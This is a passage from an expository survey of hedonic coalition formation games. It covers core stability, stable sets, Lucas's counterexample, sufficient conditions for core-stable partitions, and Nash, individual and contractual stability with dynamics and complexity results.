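2. C3, now by itself with 2/3, forms a group with B1. The members of C3 rise to 4/5, and so do those of B1, who had 4/7.
3. A1 now has only B5 for company and gets 4/5. C1 gets 4/5 with B4. A1 and C1 join each other, and all their members get 5/6.

The result is the starting partition with every number raised by two. Five such rounds, or fifteen moves, return the agents to the starting partition. Brandl and colleagues rule out all other partitions case by case, using the fact that each A clique and its C clique can always secure 5/6 together.

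Other kinds of values allow much smaller examples. The round-table game also has no core-stable partition when its agents use averages. Aziz and colleagues give a six-agent game with symmetric values, some of them very negative, and Brandl and colleagues report one with 15 agents in which no value is negative. For mutual friendship, Aziz and colleagues did not know whether a game with fewer than 40 agents could lack a core-stable partition. *ε-fractional Core Stability in Hedonic Games* (2023) still uses the 40-agent game and extends it to larger numbers of agents. Researchers designed these games to have no core-stable partition, so the examples don't show how often such games occur.

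### A cycle does not prove that stability is impossible

In all these games, the agents can go through a series of partitions, with a blocking coalition forming at each step to create the next, and return to the partition they started from. Any game with no stable partition must have such a cycle. Every partition in such a game has a blocking coalition, so the agents can keep moving from one partition to the next forever. There are only finitely many partitions, so one must eventually recur.

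*Stable decompositions of coalition formation games* (Bonifacio, Inarra and Neme, 2020) traces such cycles to the agents' preferences. It defines a ring as a circular list of at least three coalitions in which the agents that belong to two consecutive coalitions all prefer the later one. The pairs ab, bc and ac form a ring. The paper proves that, if the remaining members of a broken coalition end up alone, a game has a cycle of partitions if and only if it has a ring of coalitions. A game without rings therefore has a core-stable partition. *Solidarity to achieve stability* (2023) notes that a common ranking of coalitions is enough to exclude rings.

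The reverse does not hold, because a game can have both a ring and a core-stable partition. A small change to the roommates' preferences produces one. Suppose they find a room for three that everyone likes second best:

- a: ab > abc > ac > a
- b: bc > abc > ab > b
- c: ac > abc > bc > c

The grand coalition is now core-stable. If any pair left it together, one member would gain and the other would lose. For example, a would like to leave with b, but b prefers to stay. The old cycle also remains. If a and b form a coalition without c, bc blocks, then ac, then ab.

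Agents already in the cycle may never reach the stable partition. When a and b are together, a has its first choice and will not join any other coalition, including the room for three, so only bc can block. At each later step too, one agent has its first choice and only one pair can block. Three agents who start alone could move straight into the room for three and stay there, but if two of them pair up first, successive blocking coalitions will never lead to it. Bonifacio and colleagues give a seven-agent game with two stable partitions and a separate cycle of five partitions that the agents cannot leave once they are in it.

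To prove that a game has no stable partition, one must find a blocking coalition for every partition, including those the agents never try. Seeing groups form and dissolve in a cycle is therefore not enough.

### A game without a von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set

If no outcome is safe from every objection, one response is to count only some objections. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set does this for games with payments. It is a set of divisions of v(N) in which every agent gets at least what it could earn alone. One division dominates another if the members of some coalition all get more under it and could earn those payoffs by themselves. A set of divisions is stable if it meets two conditions:

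- **Internal stability:** no division in the set dominates another division in the set.
- **External stability:** some division in the set dominates each division outside it.

A coalition may still object to a division in the set, but the objection leads to a division outside the set, which another coalition can then replace with one in the set.

The three-agent majority game has an empty core, but the divisions (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½) form a stable set. None of them dominates another, because switching from one to another benefits only one agent, who earns nothing alone. In any other division, at least two agents have less than ½, and two such agents can form a pair and take ½ each.

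Such examples made it reasonable to conjecture that every game has a stable set. Lucas (1968), in *A game with no solution*, refuted the conjecture with a game for ten players. Diamantoudi and Xue (2005), in *Lucas' Counter Example Revisited*, list its values:

| Coalitions | Value of each |
|---|---|
| All ten players | 5 |
| {1,3,5,7,9} | 4 |
| {3,5,7,9}, {1,5,7,9}, {1,3,7,9} | 3 |
| {3,5,7}, {1,5,7}, {1,3,7}, {3,5,9}, {1,5,9}, {1,3,9} | 2 |
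| {1,4,7,9}, {3,6,7,9}, {2,5,7,9} | 2 |
| {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8}, {9,10} | 1 |
| All others | 0 |

This game has a non-empty core. If each odd-numbered player gets 4/5 and each even-numbered player 1/5, no coalition can do better. Any stable set must include the whole core, because no division dominates one in the core. Lucas shows that core divisions dominate most of the others. The difficulty comes from the divisions that are neither in the core nor dominated by it.

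Part of the remainder consists of three families of divisions. In all of them, each of the five pairs in the table shares exactly 1, and players 7 and 9 have less than 1 between them. Two of players 1, 3 and 5 each get the full 1 from their pairs, and the other gets less. The one who gets less is player 1 in family 1, player 3 in family 3 and player 5 in family 5.

For every division in family 1, there is one in family 3 that dominates it through {1,4,7,9}. Family 5 dominates family 3 in the same way through {3,6,7,9}, and family 1 dominates family 5 through {2,5,7,9}, with players 7 and 9 gaining at every step. No other division that could still belong to a stable set dominates any division in these families.

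Suppose a stable set contains a division x from family 1. Some division y in family 3 dominates x, so y must be outside the set, and the set must contain a division z from family 5 that dominates y. Some division w in family 1 dominates z, so w is outside too, and the set must contain a division u from family 3 that dominates w. But u gives players 1, 4, 7 and 9 all more than x does, and those four can earn what u gives them. So u dominates x although both are in the set, which violates internal stability. The same argument excludes families 3 and 5, so a stable set would contain nothing from the three families. But then nothing in the set would dominate the divisions in those families, which violates external stability.

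A game can have an empty core and still have a stable set, as the majority game does. Lucas's game has no stable set even though its core is nonempty. *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* proves that games with 14 or more players can have both an empty core and no stable set.

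## Which preferences guarantee a core-stable partition?

A hedonic game has a core-stable partition if its agents agree enough about which coalitions are good, or if few enough coalitions can form. Some of the conditions that guarantee this restrict how all the agents' preferences fit together, while others restrict each agent's preferences separately, regardless of the others' preferences. The difference matters when agents serve different principals, because no principal controls the preferences of other principals' agents.

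### A common ranking

A game has a common ranking if one list of coalitions, from best to worst, agrees with every agent's own preferences. An agent that belongs to both S and T then prefers S exactly when S is higher on the list. Joseph Farrell and Suzanne Scotchmer introduced the condition in 1988 in a study of partnerships. The proof that it guarantees a core-stable partition, which Woeginger gives in a few lines, is a greedy procedure:

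1. Form the coalition at the top of the list.
2. Set its members aside, and form the highest coalition on the list that the remaining agents can make by themselves.
3. Repeat until every agent is in a coalition.

Members of the first coalition already have the best they can get, so none of them will join a blocking coalition. Members of the second coalition could only do better with someone from the first, who would refuse to join them. The same reasoning applies to each later coalition.

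If A, B and C from the earlier example must split their earnings equally, the list is AB (4 each), AC (3.5), ABC (3⅓), BC (3) and then each agent alone (0). The procedure pairs A with B and leaves C alone. This partition is stable, although it earns 2 less than the grand coalition.

Two coalitions may tie on the list only if every agent who belongs to both is indifferent between them. Woeginger's wording omits this requirement. Without it, a list that tied every coalition would be consistent with any preferences, including those of the three roommates.

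Woeginger also mentions roommates who are points in space and prefer whoever is nearest. The distance between two roommates is the same for both, so listing the pairs from closest to farthest gives a common ranking. The guarantee does not extend to groups of three in which each agent wants the smallest total distance to its two companions. That total can differ between members of the same group, and some arrangements of points have no stable division into threes.

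A common ranking is a strict condition for agents with different principals, because any two agents who could both belong to either of two coalitions must prefer the same one. Principals with different aims will rarely agree to that extent by chance, but a rule for sharing output can align their interests. *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation* (2012) characterises the rules that guarantee stability.

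### Agreement at the top

The greedy procedure needs only a best coalition among the agents not yet assigned, not the whole list. Banerjee and colleagues turned this into a weaker condition, the top-coalition property. A coalition S within a set V of agents is a top coalition of V if every member of S likes S at least as much as any other coalition that member could form within V. A game has the top-coalition property if every set of agents has a top coalition.

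Suppose that the three roommates find a room for three that all of them like best:

- a: abc > ab > ac > a
- b: abc > bc > ab > b
- c: abc > ac > bc > c

Agents a, b and c have no common ranking, because their preferences over the pairs still form a cycle. But all three prefer abc to any other coalition, and any two of them would rather pair up than be alone, so every set of agents has a top coalition.

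Dimitrov (2005), in *On top coalitions, common rankings, and semistrict core stability*, shows that partitions built in this way also survive some objections that do not benefit everyone. Suppose that a and c both want b as their only partner, and b likes them equally. If b is with a, then c would gain by taking b away, and b would be no worse off. Under a strict definition of stability, this is a valid objection, and no partition is stable. Under Dimitrov's "semistrict" definition, an objection is valid only if at least one of the members drawn from each existing coalition gains. Since b gains nothing, the pair ab is safe. The top-coalition property guarantees a semistrictly stable partition, but not a strictly stable one.

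Banerjee and colleagues weaken the condition further to allow some competition inside a coalition. Suppose that firm a owns data that firms b and c both need. Firm a would like to work with both, and each of the others would like to have a to itself:

- a: abc > ab > ac > a
- b: ab > abc > bc > b
- c: ac > abc > bc > c

The three firms have no top coalition, but abc is a weak top coalition, which means that its members can be divided into layers. Members of the first layer cannot do better in any available coalition. Members of later layers may prefer another coalition, but only one that includes someone from an earlier layer. Here a is in the first layer, and b and c are in the second. Both b and c prefer a smaller coalition, but each needs a for it, and a will not leave abc.

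A game has the weak top-coalition property if every set of agents has a weak top coalition. The greedy procedure then works as before. Suppose a blocking coalition includes members of the coalition formed first. Those from the earliest layer represented could gain only if the blocking coalition also included someone from an even earlier layer, which is impossible.

This version applies when principals compete for the same partner, provided the partner is content with the result. It is still restrictive, because every set of agents must contain such a coalition, and a single trio with circular preferences violates it.

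### Balanced collections of coalitions

In *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (2002), Bogomolnaia and Jackson adapt the idea of balance from games with payments to hedonic games. They call a game ordinally balanced if, for every balanced collection of coalitions, some partition puts each agent in a coalition it likes at least as much as its worst coalition in the collection.

The roommate game in which each agent ranks the room for three second (a: ab > abc > ac > a, and cyclically for b and c) has no weak top coalition, but it is ordinally balanced. With three agents, the only balanced collection that needs checking is the three pairs. Each roommate prefers the room for three to the worse of its two pairs, so the partition that puts all three together satisfies the condition for ordinal balance.

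The proof that ordinal balancedness is sufficient uses a theorem by the economist Herbert Scarf. The theorem implies that every hedonic game has a balanced collection of coalitions such that no coalition would make all its members better off than in their worst coalitions in the collection. Ordinal balancedness then guarantees a partition in which everyone does at least as well as in that worst coalition. A blocking coalition would have to make all its members better off than in this partition, and therefore better off than in their worst coalitions, which Scarf's theorem rules out.

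A common ranking does not imply ordinal balancedness, which here would require a partition that gives each agent at least as much as the worse of its two pairs. When A, B and C share equally, A's worse pair gives it 3.5, and only AB and AC give it at least that much. Either pair leaves the third agent alone with 0, although its worse pair would give it 3. No partition therefore meets the requirement, but AB with C alone is still core-stable.

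### Limits on who may team up

Some guarantees hold for any preferences because only certain coalitions can form. Gale and Shapley proved their result for two-sided markets by describing how to find a stable matching. Each agent on one side makes an offer to its favourite on the other side. Anyone who receives offers provisionally keeps the best acceptable one and rejects the rest. Rejected agents then try their next choices until no one has an offer left to make. If a proposing agent prefers someone to its final partner, it has already made that agent an offer and been turned down for something better, so the two cannot form a blocking pair.

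Letting blocking pairs form one after another is a less reliable way to reach a stable matching. Woeginger describes a market with four agents on each side and 24 possible matchings, five of them stable. If the two abandoned partners also pair up each time a blocking pair forms, only three of the other 19 matchings lead to a stable one, and the remaining 16 lead to endless cycles.

Two-sided markets are ordinally balanced because every balanced collection of single agents and cross-side pairs contains a complete partition. For the same reason, agents in an assignment game can't produce more total value by dividing their time among partners than they do in the best matching. With three sides, a core-stable partition may not exist. If every group needs one member from each side and each side has two agents, there are only four ways to form two groups, and Woeginger gives preferences for which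 all four are unstable. A core-stable partition is guaranteed if agents on two of the sides care first about each other. A stable matching pairs those two sides, and a second matching assigns the third side to the pairs, with one fixed member of each pair choosing for both.

A communication network can also limit which coalitions form. In *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (Igarashi and Elkind, 2016), agents can form a coalition only if the links among its members connect them all. Gabrielle Demange showed that a core-stable partition always exists if the network has no cycles. Her procedure picks any agent as the root and works towards it from the edge of the network. An agent's branch consists of the agent and everyone whose path to the root passes through it.

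1. Starting with the agents farthest from the root, find each agent's guarantee. This is the best coalition it can form within its branch without giving any other member less than that member's own guarantee.
2. Form the root's chosen coalition. Then do the same for each agent just below it in the network, and continue outwards until everyone has a place.

Every agent ends up with at least its guarantee. Suppose that a connected coalition T blocks the resulting partition, and let i be the member of T closest to the root. Every other member of T would do better in T than its guarantee, so T was among the coalitions that i could choose from in step 1. Agent i's guarantee is therefore at least as good as T, so i would not gain by joining T, which contradicts the assumption that T blocks.

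Igarashi and Elkind illustrate the model with a parliament in which the left and right parties can govern together only if the centre joins them. The left wants to govern with the centre but would rather be alone than in a coalition of all three. The centre wants to govern with the left and is indifferent to the right. The right wants to govern with the centre. With the centre as root, the other two parties are guaranteed only what they get alone. The centre's best permissible coalition is then with the left, so the right stays out.

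If a network contains a cycle, some preferences leave no core-stable partition. The guarantee for networks without cycles holds whatever the principals want, which is unusual. But it assumes that agents without a connecting link cannot make a deal, and adding one channel between two such agents can create a cycle.

Bogomolnaia and Jackson's other condition, weak consecutiveness, uses the simplest such network, a line. It holds if the agents can be ordered so that whenever a coalition blocks a partition, a coalition of consecutive agents also blocks it. Demange's procedure finds a partition that no coalition of consecutive agents blocks, so under this condition no coalition can block it. Politicians on a left–right scale meet the condition if they refuse any coalition that skips someone between its members.

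A common ranking does not imply weak consecutiveness. Suppose that four agents each want exactly one partner and do not care who it is. If c and d are together while a and b are alone, only ab blocks. The same holds for each of the six possible pairs, and no line makes all six pairs neighbours. The table compares this game with the other examples:

| Game | Common ranking | Top coalition | Weak top coalition | Ordinally balanced | Weakly consecutive |
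|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C with equal shares | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Four agents who want any one partner | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Roommates, room for three first | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The data owner and two rivals | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Roommates, room for three second | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Roommates, room for three last | no | no | no | no | no |

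A common ranking implies the top-coalition property, which implies the weak version. Neither ordinal balancedness nor weak consecutiveness follows from any of these three.

### A condition that is also necessary

A game can fail all five conditions and still have a core-stable partition. One example combines two trios, the roommates who rank the three-person room second and A, B and C under equal shares, and assumes that no one will form a coalition with a member of the other trio. *The core-partition of a hedonic game* (Iehlé, 2007) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a core-stable partition to exist.

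Iehlé's condition, pivotal balancedness, changes which collections of coalitions count as balanced. It depends on a choice of one or more key members for every possible coalition. A collection is balanced if its coalitions can have weights such that, for each agent, the weights of the coalitions in which that agent is a key member add up to 1. The game is pivotally balanced if, for some choice of key members, every such balanced collection has a matching partition. If all members of every coalition are key members, this is ordinary ordinal balancedness. The working-paper version, *The core-partition of hedonic games*, brings several other sufficient conditions under the same framework.

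To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a core-stable partition exists, and let the key members of each coalition S be the members who would not gain by moving to S. Every coalition has at least one key member, because otherwise it would block the partition. For each agent, every balanced collection then contains a coalition that the agent likes no better than its own coalition in the stable partition. The stable partition therefore matches every balanced collection.

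For A, B and C, the stable partition makes A the only key member of AC and B the only key member of BC. C is a key member only when alone, so the three pairs, which caused ordinal balancedness to fail, are no longer a balanced collection.

This argument also shows why the condition is a poor test. The obvious way to choose the key members is to start from a stable partition, but then the test is unnecessary. Trying every choice takes much more work than looking for a stable partition directly. Three agents have five partitions but 189 ways to choose key members. Four agents have 15 partitions and more than 26 million ways to choose key members, and each choice still requires checking the balanced collections.

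### Friends and enemies

All the conditions on preferences so far depend on what several agents want at once. *Simple Priorities and Core Stability in Hedonic Games*, by Dimitrov and three co-authors, describes two kinds of preference that an agent can adopt by itself. Each agent regards every other agent as either a friend or an enemy. An agent that prioritizes friends prefers the coalition with more friends or, if those numbers are equal, the one with fewer enemies. An agent that prioritizes avoiding enemies prefers the coalition with fewer enemies or, if those numbers are equal, the one with more friends. Both kinds of preference are additively separable, and each guarantees a core-stable partition if all agents share it.

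When agents put friends first, the strongly connected components of their friendship graph form a core-stable partition. This graph has an arrow from each agent to each of its friends, and two agents are in the same component if each can reach the other by following arrows.

To prove this, suppose a coalition S blocks it. Arrows that leave a component never lead back to it, so among the components with members in S, at least one, C, has no arrows to the others. If S leaves out part of C, some member of C in S loses a friend. It has no friends in S outside C to make up for this, so it is worse off. If S contains all of C, the members of C keep the same friends and have at least as many enemies as before. In both cases, someone in S does not gain.

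When avoiding enemies comes first, an agent would rather be alone than with even one enemy, so only cliques can belong to a core-stable partition or block one. Every member of a clique of k agents has k − 1 friends and no enemies, so all agents share one ranking of cliques, with larger ones preferred. The greedy procedure forms the largest clique, removes it and repeats. Finding the largest clique is computationally hard, unlike finding the strongly connected components.

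The two priorities can lead to different groups. Suppose a's only friend is b, b's only friend is c, and c's only friend is a. If friends come first, all three stay together. Agent a would prefer to be alone with b, but b would then have no friend. If avoiding enemies comes first, each agent stays alone, because no friendship is mutual.

*Core Stability in Hedonic Games among Friends and Enemies* (Ota, Barrot and colleagues) adds neutral agents, whose presence in a group makes no difference to the agent judging it. If agents put friends first, a core-stable partition still always exists, and the proof above still works. If they put avoiding enemies first, a core-stable partition is no longer guaranteed, because members of the same group may now have different numbers of friends in it.

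The counterexample has five groups of three friends arranged in a circle. Each agent regards everyone in the next group as a friend, but regards only two agents in the previous group as friends and the third as neutral. Agents two groups apart are enemies. When two adjacent groups join, each member of the earlier group has five friends and each member of the later group has four. Each group therefore prefers joining the group after it to joining the one before it. With five groups, one is always left over, and the group before it leaves its partner to join it. Ota and colleagues also rule out partitions that split up the groups of three.

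A core-stable partition also always exists when agents judge a coalition by its best other member, prefer the smaller of two coalitions with the same best member, and never rank two others equally. The roommates whose second choice is the room for three are an example of agents who compare coalitions this way. Suppose each agent points at its favourite. Following the pointers eventually leads round a circle, and the agents in the circle form a coalition. A blocking coalition that included any of them would have to include that agent's favourite, then the favourite's favourite, and so on until it contained the whole circle. It would then be no smaller than the coalition they already have, so nobody in the circle would gain. Woeginger repeats this step for the remaining agents until all have a coalition.

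### Agents who care about their friends' interests

In *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games*, Rothe and Schlotter (2025) study agents who put friends before enemies but also consider how well their friends are doing. The models allow three degrees of altruism. An agent may use its friends' scores only to break ties, weigh them equally with its own, or put them first. It may consider either the average or the lowest of those scores. In every version, only friends in the same coalition count.

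In an example with five agents, a, b and c are all friends, d is a friend of b, c and e, and e has no other friends. An agent's own score is 5 for each friend in its coalition minus 1 for each enemy:

| Agent | Own score with all five together | Own score without e | Lowest score among itself and its friends, all five | The same, without e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| b and c | 14 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
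| d | 14 | 9 | 2 | 9 |

If the agents consider only their own scores, the grand coalition is core-stable because d will not leave its friend e. If they consider the lowest score among themselves and their friends, a, b, c and d all gain by leaving e. Agent e has a low score because it is among enemies, and that score counts against d only while the two are together. This kind of altruism therefore gives d a reason to leave its worst-off friend. The game still has a core-stable partition, with a, b and c in one coalition and d and e in another.

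Rothe and Schlotter prove that checking whether a given partition is core-stable is coNP-complete, and so probably intractable for large games, in the four versions of altruistic games that earlier work had left open. How hard it is to decide whether an altruistic game has a core-stable partition at all remains unknown.

### Conditions that each agent can meet alone

Pápai (2013), in *Individual Preference Restrictions in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, distinguishes restrictions on each agent's preferences from restrictions on all agents' preferences taken together. The top-coalition property and ordinal balancedness are restrictions on the preferences taken together, and either can stop holding when an agent with ordinary preferences joins. An individual restriction that guarantees stability still does so after agents join or leave, as long as the newcomers also meet it. A principal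 can also build such a restriction into its own agent without knowing what the other principals want. Pápai does not examine whether agents have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Under Pápai's main condition, Intersection Restriction, an agent that prefers each of two coalitions to being alone must rank the coalition made up of their common members at least as high as the worse of the two. For example, an agent that prefers both abc and abd to being alone must rank ab at least as high as one of them.

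Under this condition, agents who start alone can reach a core-stable partition just by merging. Each step forms a smallest blocking coalition. Suppose that such a coalition T would take some members of an existing coalition S and leave others behind. Those who leave prefer T to S, so by the condition they also prefer a coalition of just themselves together to S. (If T lies entirely inside S, this holds without the condition.) But then this smaller coalition would have blocked when S formed, which contradicts the choice of S as a smallest blocking coalition. Each new coalition therefore absorbs existing ones whole, and with n agents the process ends after at most n − 1 mergers.

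Pápai proves that no weaker individual condition suffices if the set of permitted preferences is rich enough, which roughly means that an agent must remain free to treat certain others as indispensable, intolerable, irrelevant or interchangeable. For principals who want that freedom, Intersection Restriction is very restrictive because it rules out choosing between rival partners. For example, a purchasing agent that would gladly work with either of two suppliers, but not with both, violates the condition because the two coalitions share only the purchasing agent itself.

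The guarantees for friends-first agents and for two-sided markets still hold under such choices because they restrict agents in ways that Pápai's theorem does not. A friends-first agent with two friends must accept a coalition with either friend alone, so it cannot require one particular friend in every coalition. In a two-sided market, buyers may team up only with sellers and sellers only with buyers, whereas Pápai's theorem restricts every agent in the same way.

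## What if agents can leave only one at a time?

A blocking coalition can form only if its members find one another, agree on a plan and leave together. Agents that cannot coordinate in this way can still move one at a time, each leaving its coalition to join another existing one or to be alone. Whether such a move succeeds depends on who can veto it. Suppose that a group with a veto uses it whenever the move would make any of its members worse off. Four concepts of stability then differ only in which groups have a veto:

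| Concept | Group the agent leaves | Group the agent joins |
|---|---|---|
| Nash stability | no veto | no veto |
| Individual stability | no veto | veto |
| Contractual Nash stability | veto | no veto |
| Contractual individual stability | veto | veto |

A partition is stable in one of these senses if no agent would gain by moving, or if every move that would benefit the mover is vetoed. Nash stability suits groups that cannot keep anyone out, such as the users of a public forum. Individual stability suits clubs that vote on new members. *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games* (Sung and Dimitrov, 2005) illustrates contractual Nash stability with criminal gangs, which are easier to join than to leave.

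Each added veto rules out some moves, which makes stability easier to achieve. A Nash-stable partition is therefore stable in all four senses, and a partition that is individually stable or contractually Nash-stable is also contractually individually stable.

### Single moves and group moves

Nash stability and core stability do not imply each other. When A, B and C share their earnings equally, each gets 3⅓ in the grand coalition. The grand coalition is not core-stable, because A and B would leave together to get 4 each, but it is Nash-stable, because an agent that leaves by itself gets 0. The partition with A and B together and C alone is core-stable but not Nash-stable, because C would gain by joining them. It is still individually stable, because A and B would each lose ⅔ if C joined and would veto the move if they could.

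Core stability does not imply even contractual individual stability, the weakest of the four. If a wants to be with b and b is indifferent, a partition that separates them is core-stable, because a blocking coalition must benefit all its members. But a can join b without harming anyone, so the partition is not contractually individually stable. Strict core stability does imply individual stability, because it lets a coalition block when some members gain and none lose.

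Single moves are much easier to check than group moves. Thirty agents have fewer than 900 possible single moves from any partition, but they can form more than a billion coalitions. Guo and colleagues chose Nash stability for their language-model agents partly because it is quick to verify.

### Pursuit

Two agents are enough for a game with no Nash-stable partition. Suppose a wants company and b wants to be alone. If they are together, b leaves, and if they are apart, a joins b. The partition that keeps them apart is core-stable and individually stable, since b would veto a's arrival, but under Nash stability b has no veto.

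Conditions that guarantee a core-stable partition may therefore fail to guarantee a Nash-stable one. If agents a and b both put friends first, but a sees b as a friend and b sees a as an enemy, a will want to join b whenever they are apart, and b will want to leave whenever they are together. A common ranking of coalitions is not enough either. *On the Nash Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (Hasan, Gorce and Altman, 2014) gives an example in which four agents split the gains from cooperation equally, so they all rank coalitions by gain per member. Agent 1 and a partner gain 0.90 in total if the partner is agent 3, 0.87 if it is agent 4 and 0.86 if it is agent 2. A trio that includes agent 1 gains between 0.24 and 0.28 in total. Every other coalition of two or more makes a loss, so its members would rather be alone. No partition of these agents is Nash-stable. If agent 1 is in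 a pair, each agent left out wants to join it. If agent 1 is in a trio, it would rather pair up with the agent left out. If all four are alone, agent 1 wants to join one of the others.

### What a veto can and cannot prevent

Giving groups a veto over newcomers keeps out unwelcome pursuers, but the game with three roommates whose preferences form a cycle still has no individually stable partition. In every partition of that game, some agent gains by leaving to be alone or to join a lone agent who is glad to accept. The game with five agents at a round table has no individually stable partition either.

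A veto for the group left behind does help the roommates. If a and b share a room, b cannot leave for c, because a would be worse off alone. But the veto can also trap agents. Sung and Dimitrov show that the grand coalition of the round-table game is contractually Nash-stable. Each of the five agents values its neighbours at 2 and 1 and the other two agents at −4 each, so it gets −5 and would rather be alone. All five would gain if the group broke up, but none can leave first because its two neighbours would be worse off without it.

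Some games have no contractually Nash-stable partition. In another example by Sung and Dimitrov, agents 1, 2 and 3 each value agent 4 at 1. Agent 1 values agent 3 at −2, agent 3 values agent 2 at −2, and agent 2 values agent 1 at −2. All other values are 0. Nobody loses when 1, 2 or 3 leaves, so nobody vetoes the move. If one of these three is alone with agent 4, the agent it dislikes wants to join them, and the one who was there first then leaves.

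### When both groups have a veto

A contractually individually stable partition always exists. The proof uses Pareto-optimal partitions, where no other partition makes some agent better off without making another worse off.

1. Start from any partition and keep switching to one that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. No partition can recur, because no agent's payoff ever falls and at least one rises at each step. There are only finitely many partitions, so the process ends, and it can end only at a Pareto-optimal one.
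2. Suppose that in this partition an agent could still gain by a move that neither group vetoes. The mover would gain and no member of either group would lose. All other agents would be unaffected, because in a hedonic game they care only about their own coalition. The move would therefore make someone better off and nobody worse off, which is impossible in a Pareto-optimal partition.

The converse is false. The grand coalition at the round table is contractually individually stable, but every agent would be better off if all were alone.

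### Symmetric values

Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that every additively separable game with symmetric values has a Nash-stable partition, so these games need no vetoes. Values are symmetric if, for example, each pair of members in a coalition earns something together and splits it equally.

Let v(i,j) be the value that agents i and j assign to each other. If i moves from coalition S to coalition T, its gain is

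g = (sum of v(i,j) over the members j of T) − (sum of v(i,j) over the other members j of S).

Each member j of T gains v(i,j) from i's arrival, and each remaining member j of S loses v(i,j). By symmetry, these changes also add up to g. Total welfare, the sum of all agents' payoffs, therefore rises by 2g. If agents move only when they gain, total welfare rises with every move, so no partition can recur and the moves must end at a Nash-stable partition.

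Symmetry matters because without it, a move that benefits one agent need not raise total welfare. In the pursuit game, a values b at 1 and b values a at −1, so total welfare is 0 whether they are together or apart, and the moves can go on forever.

The six-agent game with no core-stable partition has symmetric values, so it must have a Nash-stable one. The partition {1,2,3}, {5,6}, {4} is Nash-stable because no single agent gains by moving. Agent 1 gets 10 and would get 9 by joining agents 5 and 6. Agent 3 gets 9 and would get 6 by joining agent 4. Agent 4 would like to be with agent 3, but joining that group would also put it with agents 1 and 2, which it values at −33 each. However, agents 3, 4 and 5 would all gain by leaving their groups to form a new one together.

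The welfare argument fails for this group because its new ties are between members, while the ties it breaks are with outsiders. The ties among 3, 4 and 5 are worth 6 + 4 + 5 = 15, and both ends of each tie are in the group, so the group gains 30. The ties it breaks with agents 1, 2 and 6 are also worth 15, but only one end of each is in the group, so the group and the outsiders lose 15 each. Total welfare therefore stays at 42, as it does throughout that game's cycle. A single mover is at one end of every tie it makes or breaks, so its gain is always half the change in total welfare.

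### How long the moves can take

The welfare argument shows that moves eventually end in symmetric games, but *Single-Agent Dynamics in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* notes that they can take exponentially long. It cites a result by Gairing and Savani, who studied these games in *Computing Stable Outcomes in Symmetric Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, that finding a stable partition is PLS-complete even if the receiving group has a veto. This means that it is as hard as any problem in PLS, a large class of searches for a local optimum.

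Even when values are not symmetric, moves must end if both the group an agent leaves and the group it joins can veto them, because each move then benefits the mover and harms nobody. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Zech and Bullinger, 2025) shows that slightly weaker vetoes do not guarantee this. In its model, both groups vote on each move, indifferent members do not count, and the move needs a certain share of the votes.

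In one construction, agents keep moving forever even if leaving a group requires its unanimous agreement and joining one requires only a majority vote. In the smallest version, seven agents move between two groups, each of which also has one permanent, indifferent member. The receiving group approves every newcomer by two votes to one. The agent that voted against the newcomer then prefers the other group and moves there, also approved by two votes to one. Its arrival makes another agent want to leave, and no other move is ever available. A version with 203 agents cycles even if the receiving group requires 99% approval.

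Unless both groups must be unanimous, Zech and Bullinger prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether the moves from a given starting partition can end, and coNP-hard to decide whether they must end. Both problems are therefore probably intractable for large games. The results hold whether agents add up or average their values for their companions.

Even when a move needs the consent of everyone in both the group an agent leaves and the group it joins, agents may take a long time to reach a stable partition. Suppose that values are additive and n agents start alone. Zech and Bullinger prove that if moves that nobody vetoes lead to a stable partition with k coalitions, n − k such moves are enough to reach it. Each final coalition contains exactly one agent that never moved, and the other members can join that agent directly, in the order of their last moves. But finding this short sequence may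 require knowing the long one. In a family of games where the agents' moves imitate counting in binary, 231 agents can make more than 500,000 moves before they stop, although 230 would always be enough.

Starting alone also protects agents from the trap at the round table, because no agent's payoff ever falls and so nobody ends up worse off than alone. Zech and Bullinger leave open whether there is a fast way to find a contractually individually stable partition with this property.

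### Limits on group size

Many groups have a minimum or maximum size. For example, some hiking expeditions require groups of four to seven (Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues, 2025, *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*). A minimum raises the question of whether an agent may leave if that would make its group too small.

The welfare argument still works if every move must leave all groups at permitted sizes. Symmetric games then have a Nash-stable partition, provided that the agents can divide into groups of those sizes. Eight agents, for example, cannot divide into groups of five to seven.

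If agents may leave too small a group behind, even a contractually individually stable partition may not exist. Suppose that groups must have two or three members. One popular agent and each of three others value each other at 1, and the three others value one another at 0. The four agents must form two pairs. Either member of the pair without the popular agent would gain by joining the other pair, the popular agent would gain too, and nobody would lose. The move would leave one agent alone, which breaks the size limits, but if agents may make it anyway, no permitted partition is stable.

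Bullinger and colleagues state this result for every minimum group size of at least two and any larger maximum. Their proof uses a game with twice as many agents as the minimum, so it fails if the maximum lets all of them form one group. In that case, a game of the same kind with one more agent than the maximum has no stable partition.

Without symmetry, size limits can make a game unstable even if agents may not leave a group that would then be too small. Suppose five agents sit in a circle and each cares only about being with the next one. Without size limits, the grand coalition would satisfy them all. If groups must have two or three members, they must form a pair and a trio. Some agent in the trio always has its favourite in the pair and moves there, and nobody in the pair objects. This creates a new trio and a new pair, so an agent in the new trio has the same reason to move.

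A maximum size can also protect a group whose members can't veto newcomers, because nobody can join a full group. Bullinger and colleagues use this to prove that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete when the maximum is at least four and the minimum is smaller. They add a pursuer that the other agents want to avoid, so those agents have to fill their groups to keep it out.

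### Agents who arrive one by one

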